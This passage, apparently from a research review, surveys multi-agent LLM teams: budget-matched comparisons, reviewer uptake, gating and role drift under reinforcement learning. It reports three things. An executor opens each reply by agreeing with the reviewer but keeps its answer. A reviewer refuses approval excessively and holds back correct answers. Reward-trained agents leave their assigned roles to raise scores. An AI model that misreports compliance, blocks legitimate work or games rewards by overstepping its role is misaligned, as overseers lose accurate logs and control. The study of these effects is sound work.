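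Conversation between agents may remove some of the differences that their prompts create. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which examines how communication changes agents' output, cites earlier findings that agents often change their opinions under apparent peer pressure. Designers who want independent answers can collect them before the agents read one another's messages.

### One agent against a team with the same budget

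Teams of agents usually use more tokens than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to control for token use. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same total number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections and required combining several facts. They tested Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

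One of the five kinds of team had four named roles. A Solver and a Second Solver each tried to answer the question, a Fact Extractor listed the relevant facts, and a Skeptic pointed out possible traps. Each received a quarter of the budget, and an aggregator combined their work. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two sets of questions. The final figure for independent workers is an average of the eight separate results.

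| Arrangement | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| One agent, told to analyse the question first | 33.7% | 36.6% |
| Planner, then workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Workers on separate subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Named roles in parallel | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Independent workers and a judge | 28.0% | 31.0% |

With a budget of 500 tokens, the single agent did better than the team with named roles in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, and trailed by 0.6 points in the eighth. With 100 tokens, most of the teams did better, but Tran and Kiela note that this is too few for useful reasoning in any arrangement. Each named role had only 25. The budget excludes final answers, so the workers' messages to the aggregator may have given teams some extra reasoning that didn't count toward it.

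Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every token budget above the lowest. Their test for indistinguishability is lenient, because it treats two results as equivalent whenever their 95% intervals overlap, and results with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, two of the teams scored 66.0% with 500 tokens, while the single agent scored 60.0%. But Gemini's budget is the hardest to control. A single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below its token limit, while a team made several calls and produced more.

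There is also a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Information about Y can be lost when agents turn C into M, but it cannot be gained. In the notation of information theory, where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, this is the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

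Tran and Kiela show that the lowest possible error rate for someone who reads C is no higher than for someone who reads only M, because whoever has C could write the same messages and then do whatever the team would have done with them.

This result applies to ideal readers, and real models aren't ideal. Tran and Kiela allow for this and predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, which is also one of the main reasons designers give for dividing the work. The argument also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, which is no longer true when a teammate runs a test or searches the web.

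These experiments test whole teams, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels. If a team with roles loses to a single agent, the role names might still have helped a little, but less than dividing the budget hurt. The study's closest test of labels compares the named roles with independent workers, who all simply answer the question. With 500 tokens, the named roles scored about 5 points higher. But the independent workers also produced more random output, and their judge had to pick one answer instead of combining several. Either difference could explain the gap.

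### Where a team does better

Teams that can use more tokens than a single agent often outperform it. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a team built with AgentVerse scored 3.4 points higher than a single Llama agent and 2.7 points higher than a single Qwen agent. But the teams in the study used about 20 times as many tokens as a single-call method, and two of the four kinds of team still did slightly worse than the single Qwen agent.

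*Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao et al., 2026) reports much larger gains from a system that has no fixed roles. The system divides a task into subtasks and learns from experience which agent should receive each one. It beat single agents by 8.5 to 22 points on GSM8K, 16.5 to 23.5 on a set of hard reasoning problems (BBH) and 27 to 33 on medical questions. Its average was 1.0 to 4.7 points higher than the best competing team's. The system can try several solutions and take a vote, so some of its advantage over a single agent may come from the extra attempts.

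The way the system chooses agents suggests another use for role descriptions. It first makes a shortlist, partly by comparing the text of a subtask with the capabilities listed in each agent's prompt. From the shortlist, it picks the agent with the highest value of

expected reward + bonus for uncertainty

The expected reward depends on the agent's past results and current workload, among other things. The bonus leads the system to try agents it knows little about. After the task, the system updates its estimates based on the result.

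A role description can therefore help a team send work to a suitable agent, even if it doesn't make that agent more skilled. This only works if the agents differ and the descriptions are accurate. Symphony-Coord can learn to avoid an agent that performs worse than its description suggests, but it can't learn how well an agent performs if that agent never makes the shortlist. The system's results were weak before it had learned from feedback, so the descriptions were not enough on their own.

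### Training agents for their roles

Developers can also make agents differ by training them separately. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, built a planner and an executor for text-based simulations of science experiments (ScienceWorld), household tasks (ALFWorld) and crafting objects from recipes (TextCraft). The planner sets a subgoal, such as going to the kitchen. The executor takes one action at a time until it reports that the subgoal is complete, and then the planner sets the next one.

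Both agents run on the same base model, but each has its own adapter. The planner learns by imitating examples of good subgoals. The executor learns through reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to rewards. It trains first on recorded attempts and then on its own attempts.

Park and Kwon tested which of these choices mattered by changing them one at a time. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on tasks similar to those in training. The ScienceWorld column shows scores that include credit for partial progress, while the other two columns show success rates.

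| Version | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and executor share an adapter | 52.5 | 48.6% | 11.1% |
| Separate adapters (full system) | 67.6 | 57.9% | 35.6% |
| Separate adapters, both learn by imitation | 60.5 | 49.6% | 22.5% |
| Separate adapters, both learn from rewards | 57.6 | 56.2% | 18.0% |
| Separate adapters, training methods swapped | 48.8 | 53.6% | 12.5% |

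Separate adapters improved results in all three environments and more than tripled the success rate in TextCraft. On unfamiliar types of tasks, they raised the ScienceWorld score from 24.6 to 30.7 and the ALFWorld success rate from 48.6% to 56.4%.

In another set of ScienceWorld tests, a single agent that chose its actions without a planner scored 56.0. A planner and executor with separate adapters scored 60.7, while a pair that shared one adapter scored 45.6. Splitting the work between two roles lowered the score unless each role had its own adapter. The split could also hurt a team whose planner and executor differ only in their prompts, although those agents haven't gone through the conflicting training that the shared adapter did.

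It is unclear how much of the gain comes from specialisation. The shared adapter had to learn planning by imitation and execution from rewards, and one kind of training may have interfered with the other. Two adapters can also store more than one of the same size. Testing a larger shared adapter would show whether the extra capacity matters. Swapping the two trained adapters would test specialisation more directly, because if they have specialised, each should do noticeably worse at the other's task.

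Still, the label "planner" is better justified here than in most teams, because the agent was trained only on setting subgoals and the executor acts on the subgoals it receives. Park and Kwon traced only 2 of 54 failed ALFWorld attempts to a bad subgoal on familiar kinds of task, and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. Most failures occurred during execution, so a developer who wanted to improve this team would know to work on the executor first.

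Training can also change a role so that its original name may no longer describe what it does. Zeng and colleagues turned their seven role prompts into steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations. They built a larger set from these vectors, trained it further and used a small router to mix several vectors for each question. Average accuracy rose to 69.3% with Llama and 71.5% with Qwen, well above the results with role prompts, though the prompts had no such training. For mathematics, the router relied heavily on the vector that started as the mathematician. For medical questions, it combined those that started as the teacher, the skeptic and the doctor. After training, a name like "skeptic" identifies only a vector's starting point, and finding out what the vector now does would require testing it by itself.

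## Does the agent called reviewer get errors corrected?

A team corrects an error only if the reviewer notices that the answer is wrong (detection), the team changes the answer in response (uptake), and the new answer is right (repair). Suppose the invented team from the beginning has arrived at 53 and the reviewer objects that the planner counted some numbers twice. If the executor thanks the reviewer and repeats 53, there is detection without uptake. If the executor instead subtracts too few numbers and answers 48, there is uptake without repair.

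The label "reviewer" describes at most the first step. The other two steps depend on the agent that writes the next answer and on the rules for passing criticism along.

### A reviewer or an open discussion

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured the three steps separately. The study has the same first author as *Beyond Division of Labor* and came out shortly before it. It covers 4,181 competition problems from a cleaned version of Omni-MATH, with gpt-oss-120b playing every agent and also the evaluator that knows the reference answers. The researchers compared four arrangements:

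- A single agent answers once.
- A single agent has up to three tries, with a hint from the evaluator after each failure.
- A planner, an executor and a reviewer have up to three tries, with two rounds of planning, solving and reviewing in each.
- Three peers have up to three tries. In each, they discuss the problem, one speaking at a time, and then each can approve, reject or revise the shared answer. They submit it only if all three approve.

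| Arrangement | Correct at first submission | Correct in the end | Tokens per problem | Evaluator calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Team with a reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

The team with a reviewer solved 6.4 percentage points more problems than the single agent with retries but used about eight times as many tokens, or roughly 5.5 million extra tokens for each additional problem solved. Omni-MATH sorts problems into ten levels of difficulty, and nearly all of the gain was on the harder ones. The gain was at most about 2 points on the two easiest levels and between 10 and 16 points on levels six to nine.

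The team was clearly better than one agent on hard problems. The comparison can't show that the reviewer was responsible, because the team also had a planner and a far larger budget.

### What became of the criticism

When the reviewer rejected an answer, the answer was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the peers in the open discussion. The published counts imply that the peers rejected about 51% of the correct answers they considered, against about 22% for the reviewer. But the reviewer also missed more errors, approving 25% of the wrong answers, while the peers approved 13%.

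Precision also depends on how many wrong answers there are to find. By the same counts, about 64% of the answers that reached the reviewer were wrong, compared with 52% in the discussion. Rejecting answers at random would therefore have given a precision of 0.64 for the reviewer and 0.52 for the discussion. The dedicated reviewer still judged answers better, but part of the gap between its precision of 0.861 and the discussion's 0.644 comes from its having a larger share of wrong answers to find.

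Yang, Jiang and colleagues call a criticism useful if the answer it rejected was wrong. There were 5,253 useful criticisms in the team with a reviewer and 5,214 in the discussion. The next answer was different after 33.6% of useful criticisms in the team with a reviewer and 93.5% in the discussion. It was correct after 5.1% of all useful criticisms in the team with a reviewer and 28.6% in the discussion.

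| Out of 100 useful criticisms | Team with a reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| The answer stayed the same | 66 | 6 |
| The answer changed but was still wrong | 29 | 65 |
| The answer became correct | 5 | 29 |

Uptake explains only part of the difference in the last row, because the executor's new answers were also worse. When the team with a reviewer changed a wrong answer, the new one was right 15.1% of the time, compared with 30.6% in the discussion. If the executor had changed its answer as often as the peers did, but still been right only 15.1% of the time, the team would have repaired 14 out of 100 answers.

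An executor that often ignores criticism also ignores bad criticism. When the reviewer rejected a correct answer, the answer stayed correct 92% of the time, compared with 71% in the discussion. Across good and bad criticism, the team with a reviewer corrected about 270 wrong answers and made about 70 correct ones wrong, while the discussion corrected about 1,490 and made about 840 wrong.

The researchers also compared the first draft in each attempt with the team's answer at the end of that attempt. The team with a reviewer corrected 11.0% of its wrong drafts, and the discussion corrected 25.7%. The net gains were closer. After subtracting the correct drafts that each arrangement made wrong, the share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points in the team with a reviewer and 6.7 in the discussion. These rates imply that about 64% of first drafts were wrong in the team with a reviewer,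 compared with about 41% in the discussion. A good part of the discussion's lead in accuracy therefore probably comes from better first drafts. Its first shared answer comes from a poll and a debate among three agents, whereas the reviewer's team starts from whatever the executor wrote.

The team with a reviewer had a "neglect rate" of 48.8%, which is the share of tries beginning with a wrong draft that ended with the same wrong answer. This rate is easy to misread because the study's formula also counts drafts that the reviewer had approved, where the executor had no criticism to neglect.

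### A sound objection with a wrong correction

A criticism counts as useful even if the reviewer misunderstands the error or suggests something equally wrong. One of the study's own examples shows this. The problem asks for the largest starting value a₀ for which the following sequence stays bounded:

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ² − 2^−(2020·2ⁿ − 1)

The correct value is 1 + 2^−2020, and the executor answered 1. The reviewer objected that some slightly larger starting values also keep the sequence bounded, and it proposed √(1 + 2^−2019). The objection was correct, because that starting value gives a₁ = 1 and the sequence never grows from there. The team submitted 1 anyway, and the evaluator rejected it.

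The reviewer was right that the executor had made a mistake, but its own value was also wrong, about 2^−4041 below the right answer. A team that adopted it should therefore have failed as well, although Yang, Jiang and colleagues present this as a correct review that the team failed to use.

The executor also had no chance to respond to the proposal, which came at the end of the second and last round of that try. The software then submitted the answer the team already had. When the researchers allowed more rounds, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.3%, and token use rose from 400,000 to 557,000 per problem. A shortage of rounds is therefore at most a small part of the explanation.

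The example from the open discussion uses a different problem, which asks for every number that could be left after someone repeatedly pairs up the numbers from 1 to 1024 and replaces each pair with its difference. The group's draft wrongly included 1024. One peer proposed a list ending at 1022, the software made this the shared answer, and the group submitted it successfully. That peer had already given the correct list in the opening poll, so it contributed a second solution that replaced the first, rather than commenting on someone else's work until they improved it.

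The two arrangements have different rules for such a replacement. A peer's revision can directly become the shared answer, while the reviewer's comments go into a separate field of the executor's prompt, labelled as advice, and the executor writes the next answer. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gap in uptake reflects these rules. A designer could also let the reviewer replace the answer, but it would then be a refiner in the threat-modelling scheme described earlier, and no agent would be left to check the replacement.

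### Two attempts to make the executor listen

Yang, Jiang and colleagues tried two changes to how the executor receives criticism. In the first, the executor had to begin its reply by acknowledging what the reviewer had noted. In the second, the software placed the criticism next to the current answer in the executor's main working context, instead of in the advice field. The main text and the appendix give slightly different uptake figures, so the table shows both.

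| Version of the team | Correct in the end | Uptake | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Executor must acknowledge criticism | 82.5% | 17.5% or 20.0% | 3.2% |
| Criticism in the working context | 86.3% | 22.7% or 24.7% | 4.4% |

Requiring an acknowledgement made things worse. The researchers suggest that the executor could easily comply with the new instruction by writing the sentence and leaving the answer unchanged. Of the three versions of the team, this one would probably mislead a reader of the log the most, because every reply opens by agreeing with the reviewer.

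The second change improved accuracy slightly. Comparing it with the version that requires acknowledgement, the researchers take this as a sign that executors are more likely to act on criticism when it is in front of them. But uptake and repair were both lower than in the original team, so the gain in accuracy can't come from the executor following more of the useful criticism. The researchers suggest that the team may have solved some problems before a useful criticism was needed, leaving harder cases in the count. Both versions had much lower uptake than the discussion.

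### A smaller model reverses the ranking

The researchers repeated the comparison on 835 of the problems with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, as the agents. The reviewer was again more precise than the peers (0.881 against 0.722), and its useful criticisms again changed the answer far less often. Uptake was 9.2% with the reviewer and 74.2% in the discussion, and repair was 0.9% with the reviewer and 17.4% in the discussion.

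This time, however, the team with a reviewer was more accurate. It solved 65.6% of the problems, compared with 60.5% for the single agent with retries and 58.7% for the open discussion. The discussion did worse than the single agent even though it made about 19 times as many model calls.

A team can therefore benefit on balance from a reviewer that repairs fewer than one in a hundred of the wrong answers it catches. High uptake is good only if the criticism is mostly right and the agents can produce a better answer, and a weaker model may fail on both counts. An overseer can tell from uptake whether the reviewer influences the answer, but not whether it improves it.

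### A reviewer that holds answers back

The reviewer in *Beyond Division of Labor* also controls submission, so it can keep an answer from reaching the evaluator. Yang and colleagues found that first answers were no less accurate without role prompts, but what happened after a wrong first answer differed greatly depending on whether agents had those prompts.

A run counts as recovered if its first graded answer was wrong and its last one was right. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the team with roles recovered 22.2% of the runs that began with a wrong answer. The team without roles, which had a generic prompt and saw the same kind of verdicts and hints, recovered 60.9%. Both teams got the first answer wrong on 236 problems. Of these, 89 were solved only by the team without roles and 4 only by the team with roles. The team without roles also recovered more often in the other four combinations of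 model and problem set, although the difference for gemma-4 on SciBench (25.4% against 41.9%) was borderline when the researchers repeated the experiment.

The teams with roles had asked for far fewer verdicts. The table covers runs with a wrong first answer.

| Model and problems | Submissions per run, with roles | Submissions per run, without roles | Runs with roles that never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
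| gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 |
| gemma-4, SciBench | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3 of 118 |
| gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1 of 124 |

The reviewer's contract explains some of this, because it forbids approval in a cycle that has just received a failing verdict. But for gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, that rule applies to only 19% of the refusals. More than half came before the first submission, when no verdict existed. In later cycles where the reviewer was free to approve, it still declined 75% of the time, while the third agent in the team without roles declined 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues think an agent told to criticise will look for flaws until it finds some.

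Many of these refusals may have been justified. The first answer the evaluator graded in these runs was wrong, so most of the earlier drafts probably were too. But the team had little information beyond its own criticism, and outside information made a large difference to gemma-4. When the researchers withheld the verdicts and hints from the team without roles, it recovered only 5.1% of the runs and never changed its answer in 84.5% of them.

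To test the gate directly, the researchers kept the role prompts unchanged but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. They ran this test once, with gemma-4 on 400 of the problems. A fresh run of the normal team on the same problems had recovered 19.8%, and forced submission raised this to 61.3%. The share of all problems solved rose from 81.8% to 91.0%, almost the same as without roles (90.8%). The reviewer still read the team's work and mostly refused it, but its refusals no longer kept the answer from the evaluator.

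This is good evidence that the gate held the team back, since the prompts did not change, but it comes from one run with one model. The experiment also removed the whole gate, so it can't separate the effect of the contract clause from that of the reviewer's general reluctance.

### Did the team with roles use its verdicts worse?

The team without roles might also have been better at learning from each verdict. Yang and colleagues tested this by cutting that team's runs short. If the team with roles received two verdicts on a problem, the researchers counted only what the team without roles had achieved by its second. In the 998 cases where both teams had started with a wrong answer, the difference in recovery almost vanished. The team with roles was ahead by 0.9 points (95% interval from 1.4 points behind to 3.3 points ahead).

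The comparison is less informative than that narrow interval suggests. If the team with roles received only one verdict and it was a fail, neither team can count as having recovered, so the case is always a tie. This applies to 507 of the 998 cases, including 242 of the 250 with Llama-3.3. In the remaining 491 cases, the team with roles was ahead by 1.8 points, with an interval from 2.9 points behind to 6.5 ahead. The two teams may use verdicts equally well, but a moderate advantage for the team with roles would also fit the data.

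A fault in the scoring supports the same conclusion. The software graded the last answer a team had submitted, even if the team had since moved on to another. In 20 of the 998 cases, the team with roles ended with a correct answer that its reviewer had never released. Counting those answers as recoveries raised that team's lead to 2.9 points (interval 0.4 to 5.4). The researchers kept the original scoring for their main result because they had chosen it before collecting the data.

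The rescored result is the study's best evidence that role prompts help a team revise its work. It also makes the gate look worse, because on those problems the agents had found the right answer but the reviewer did not release it.

### What a strict reviewer saves

All these recoveries depend on verdicts and hints from an evaluator that has the correct answer. At most 2.3% of failing verdicts contained the answer word for word, and leaving out the affected gemma-4 runs barely changed the results, but the researchers did not check for partial giveaways. A team also can't spoil an answer after it has passed. Under these conditions, submitting often has no downside except the resources the checks use.

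Yang and colleagues call the strict gate a trade-off, not a defect. A reviewer that withholds approval saves outside evaluations, which helps when they are expensive, unreliable or unavailable. In runs where the first answer was wrong, forced submission used 4.20 verdicts per run, compared with 1.44 before. That is about 260 more verdicts for 39 more recoveries, or between six and seven per recovery. This is little work if getting a verdict means running a program, and a lot if it means a laboratory experiment. If there is no outside check, removing the gate only releases answers that the reviewer has rejected.

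A reviewer does not always save checks, though. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, the team with a reviewer called the evaluator more often than any other arrangement. Yang, Jiang and colleagues express the cost of each solved problem as

K = (T + λV) / A

where T is the number of tokens per problem, V the number of evaluator calls, A the share of problems solved and λ the price of one call, measured in tokens. With their figures, the open discussion becomes cheaper than the team with a reviewer once a call costs more than about 210,000 tokens. The single agent with retries is cheaper than the team with a reviewer at any price. The formula puts no cost on the problems that remain unsolved, and when the researchers added a penalty for those, there were some hard problems for which the team with a reviewer was the best choice.

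### The same mistake under another label

Another reason to give checking to a separate agent is that models often miss errors in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that 14 open models, none trained to reason at length, failed on average to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, although models can identify the same errors when a user presents them.

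*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's tendency to correct an error depends on how the software labels the text containing it. Chat software marks each message with its source, such as the user, a tool or the system. These markers are also called roles, but they are not job titles like "reviewer". The researchers planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept 30 problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they first repeated the claim, character for character, as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or a stored memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

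In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task they tested, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant increase. The largest increase in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, rejected the wrong arithmetic 40% of the time when it appeared only in its own reasoning and 90% when it also appeared as a user message.

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, which could explain the increase without any effect of the label. The researchers checked this with Qwen2.5-72B. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. They also varied the packaging of the repeated claim:

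| How the claim reappeared | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| It did not | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Inside a meaningless tag | 40.0% |
| As a memory supplied by the system | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart in any way accounts for up to 23 points, and presenting it as a memory from the system adds another 30. So labels affect what a model does with identical words. But no label was best everywhere. With Llama-3.3 on arithmetic, the memory label raised the rate by 87 points and the calculator label by only 3.

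The size of the effect depends on how the researchers chose the problems, since they kept only those on which the model had already failed to correct itself. Models that were good at checking their own work also had less to gain. In a smaller check, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, rejected the claim every time under every label. Most of the models that showed large effects are now old, so current ones may show smaller effects.

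The experiment also measured whether models said the claim was wrong, not whether they solved the problem. Models often recalculated and reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake. When Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers, the changes were at most 17 points in either direction, and none was statistically significant. An explicit objection still matters in a team, because another agent can't respond to an error that the reviewer noticed but didn't mention.

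A reviewer may therefore be more likely to object to a draft than the agent that wrote it, even if both run on the same model, because the reviewer receives the draft as someone else's message. Instructions can undo this. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time, but 70% of the time when instructed to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. A reviewer instructed to trust the executor's work could lose its main advantage in the same way.

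The same habit might help explain low uptake. The executor may treat the earlier answer as its own work and the reviewer's objection as an outside claim to examine and perhaps rebut. Nobody has tested this in a team, but researchers could present the same objection to the executor either as the reviewer's message or as the executor's own second thoughts. They could then change the name "reviewer" while keeping the message's source the same, to see whether the job title has any effect of its own.

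## Does training for correct answers keep the roles intact?

Most of the teams described so far ran on models not trained to work together. Developers can also train a team, often by reinforcement learning that rewards each correct final answer. Such a reward does not keep the roles intact. In two teams trained this way, accuracy rose while one agent in each increasingly departed from its role prompt.

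### What the reward leaves open

During this kind of training, the team attempts the same question several times. The training software scores the final answers and adjusts the model's weights to make messages from better attempts more likely and those from worse attempts less likely. Suppose the invented team from the beginning attempts its counting problem twice. In one run, the planner writes a plan and the executor calculates 47. In the other, the planner writes 47 and the executor repeats it. Both runs get the same reward because the score does not depend on which agent did the work. If the planner runs on a stronger model than the executor, the second kind of run will probably succeed more often, and training will then strengthen the behaviour that the planner's contract forbids.

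*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, points out that a team's credit has to be split across agents as well as over time. But splitting credit more finely wouldn't necessarily keep agents in their roles. A planner that solved the whole problem would have contributed the most, so a method that rewards contribution would reward it for overstepping its role.

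### Two teams that drifted

In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) define "role drift" as a departure from the assigned role that grows over training while the team's accuracy holds steady or improves. They looked for it by training two teams.

The first team answers yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia. A query generator turns the question into a search query, an ordinary keyword search program finds a passage, and a reader answers. The reader has instructions to use the passages and to say so if they don't support an answer. The query generator and the reader both run on Qwen2.5-3B.

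The second team answers multi-step questions from MuSiQue. A decomposer reads the question and some supporting passages and writes two to four simpler sub-questions, which a solver answers in order. The decomposer must refer to earlier answers by number, as in "What is the population of #1?", and must not fill in the names itself. The decomposer runs on Qwen2.5-7B and the solver on the much weaker Qwen2.5-0.5B. Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver partly because it gives the decomposer more to gain from doing the solver's work, so their results may overstate how far a better-matched team would drift from its assigned roles.

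Each trained agent had its own adapter. Training made ten passes through the questions, with eight attempts per question for the retrieval team and four for the decomposition team. The retrieval team had first made three passes through worked examples. The researchers repeated everything with three random seeds. They tested the retrieval team on 176 questions and the decomposition team on 200.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the reader was using the passages by swapping them for altered ones that implied the opposite answer. One question asks whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. The real passages place both in California, and the altered ones move Mount Diablo to Nevada. A reader that follows its role should answer no, while one that relies on what the model learned in its original training will still answer yes. The reader followed the altered passages 86% of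 the time before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it did so 54% of the time according to the paper's text, or 59% according to its results table.

Cao and colleagues put the score of a reader that ignores the passages at 50.6%, roughly what guessing would achieve. A reader that reliably gave the true answers from memory would score far lower, because the altered passages contradict those answers. A score near 50% therefore suggests that the reader's answers depend little on the passage and aren't reliably recalled from memory either.

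Before training, the reader model followed the altered passage 66% of the time with the role prompt and 58% with a neutral prompt that only asked for a concise answer. Training on worked examples apparently raised the first figure to 86%. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to below 66%, about the same rate as the untrained model with the neutral prompt.

The reader still used the passages to some extent. The trained team answered 45% of questions correctly with the passages the search program found, but only 19% with unrelated passages. If the reader had ignored the passages, these figures would be about the same. Both are below what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions, presumably because the reader often declines to answer.

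The researchers counted how many of the decomposer's sub-questions contained an answer that the solver was supposed to find, and the share rose from 14% to 60%. One question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer first asked where Imperial, Texas, is, but its next two sub-questions named Pecos County, which it had read in the passages, when it should have written "#1". The solver still had to find the neighbouring county, so the count seems to include sub-questions that give away only an intermediate step.

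The two agents drifted at different speeds. The reader's score fell gradually, while the decomposer's rate tripled in a single epoch after the fourth. A developer who tested the decomposer only early in training would have found nothing wrong.

### A penalty for losing the role

The swap and the count each detect one violation that the researchers anticipated. Their remedy, Role Anchor, is more general. It measures how the role prompt changes the model's predictions and penalises changes to that effect during training.

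A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Let h be the text so far and v a possible next token. Role Anchor computes the probability of v twice, once with the role prompt and once with a neutral prompt, and takes the difference of the natural logarithms:

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

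Cao and colleagues call u the role utility. It is positive for tokens that the role prompt makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. Rearranging the definition shows that the role prompt multiplies each token's neutral probability by e^u:

p(v | h, role prompt) = p(v | h, neutral prompt) · e^u(h, v)

The name "utility" comes from a mathematical identity. Any distribution q over the next token can be scored by its average utility u minus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the neutral distribution. This score equals minus the divergence of q from the role-prompted distribution, so it is highest when q is the role-prompted distribution. The model thus behaves as if it were maximising u while staying close to its default behaviour. The identity holds for any two prompts, so it isn't evidence that the model has such a goal.

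Suppose a possible next token begins the name of an answer, and the decomposer gives it a probability of 0.02 under the role prompt and 0.20 under the neutral one. Then u = log(0.02 / 0.20) = −2.30, so the role prompt cuts the probability to a tenth. After training, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.20, and u = log(0.15 / 0.20) = −0.29. The role prompt now barely suppresses the answer, cutting its probability by only a quarter. Ignoring a correction described below, the penalty for this token is the squared change in u, (−0.29 + 2.30)², or about 4.

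The correction is necessary because u can change for every token by the same amount without any change in what the role prompt favours. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if training changes the neutral predictions, the utilities shift even when the role prompt still favours one token over another as strongly as before. Role Anchor therefore subtracts the average utility of the candidate tokens, for which it uses the five most likely under the current model:

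ū(h, v) = u(h, v) − average of u(h, v′) over the candidates v′

The penalty compares these centred values with those of a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

L_role = average over positions and candidates of (ū_now − ū_before)²

Training then maximises

expected reward − λ · Σ L_role

where the sum runs over all agents with roles and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without centring, the penalty would also resist changes that make the model better at its task and leave the role prompt's effect alone.

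Role Anchor preserves the difference between an agent's behaviour under the role prompt and the neutral one, so the agent can still drift if its behaviour changes under both. Suppose there are only two candidates, the answer's name and "#1". Before training, the name has a probability of 0.02 under the role prompt and 0.20 under the neutral one. If training raises these to 0.25 and 0.80, the utilities of both candidates rise by about 1.1. Centring removes this shared rise, so the penalty is almost zero, yet the decomposer is now twelve times as likely to give the answer away. This didn't happen to the decomposer in the experiment, but the possibility is a reason to keep using direct tests such as the swap.

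The method also assumes that the role prompt already has the effect the designer wanted before reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues recommend checking this first, and in their own check the effect was small. With the role prompt, 13% of the untrained decomposer's sub-questions gave away an answer, compared with 21% with the neutral prompt. An agent anchored to its untrained behaviour keeps its original lapses along with its role. Both prompts told the agent that it was a question decomposer and explained the numbering, so the "role" that the penalty protects in this agent is mainly the ban on writing names. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that the division of labour in their mathematics team depended largely on the rule against stating an answer.

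Role Anchor needs the model's token probabilities and access to its weights, so developers can't use it on a model they can only reach through a company's interface. It increased training time by about a fifth.

### What the penalty cost

The table compares the teams near the end of training, averaged over the three seeds.

| | Reward only | Reward and Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval team: correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
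| Reader follows the altered passage | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Correct answers with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposition team: correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Sub-questions that give an answer away | 59.6% | 14.3% |

Both agents kept to their roles about as well as they had before reinforcement learning. The retrieval team gave up 7 points of accuracy for this and the decomposition team 25. Before training, the decomposition team had answered 24% of questions correctly. The reward alone added 31 points, but with Role Anchor the gain was only about 6. Cao and colleagues report that on average 86% of the gain vanished when they held the decomposer to its role, give or take 19 points over the three seeds. (The averages in the table imply 82%.)

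The researchers read this figure as showing how much of the improvement depended on breaking the role. It is at least a warning that a team's accuracy may rise because one agent is taking over. It is less reliable as a measurement, because the penalty may also have blocked legitimate learning. The researchers tried several strengths of the penalty, and the decomposer gave away fewer answers almost every time they increased it. If the penalty only removed the benefit of giving answers away, accuracy should have fallen steadily too. Instead, it was lower at medium strengths than at the highest, where it recovered to 35%. The researchers suggest that a strong penalty forces the decomposer to find a legitimate strategy. Whatever the reason, the accuracy lost at a given strength can't be treated as the amount that came from drift.

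In the same series of tests, a weak penalty seemed to help the retrieval team, but the gain in accuracy was smaller than the difference between two versions of the same baseline. Accuracy was 41% with the penalty and 34% without it, while the team trained without a penalty in the main experiment scored 45%. The reader also followed the altered passages more often with the weak penalty.

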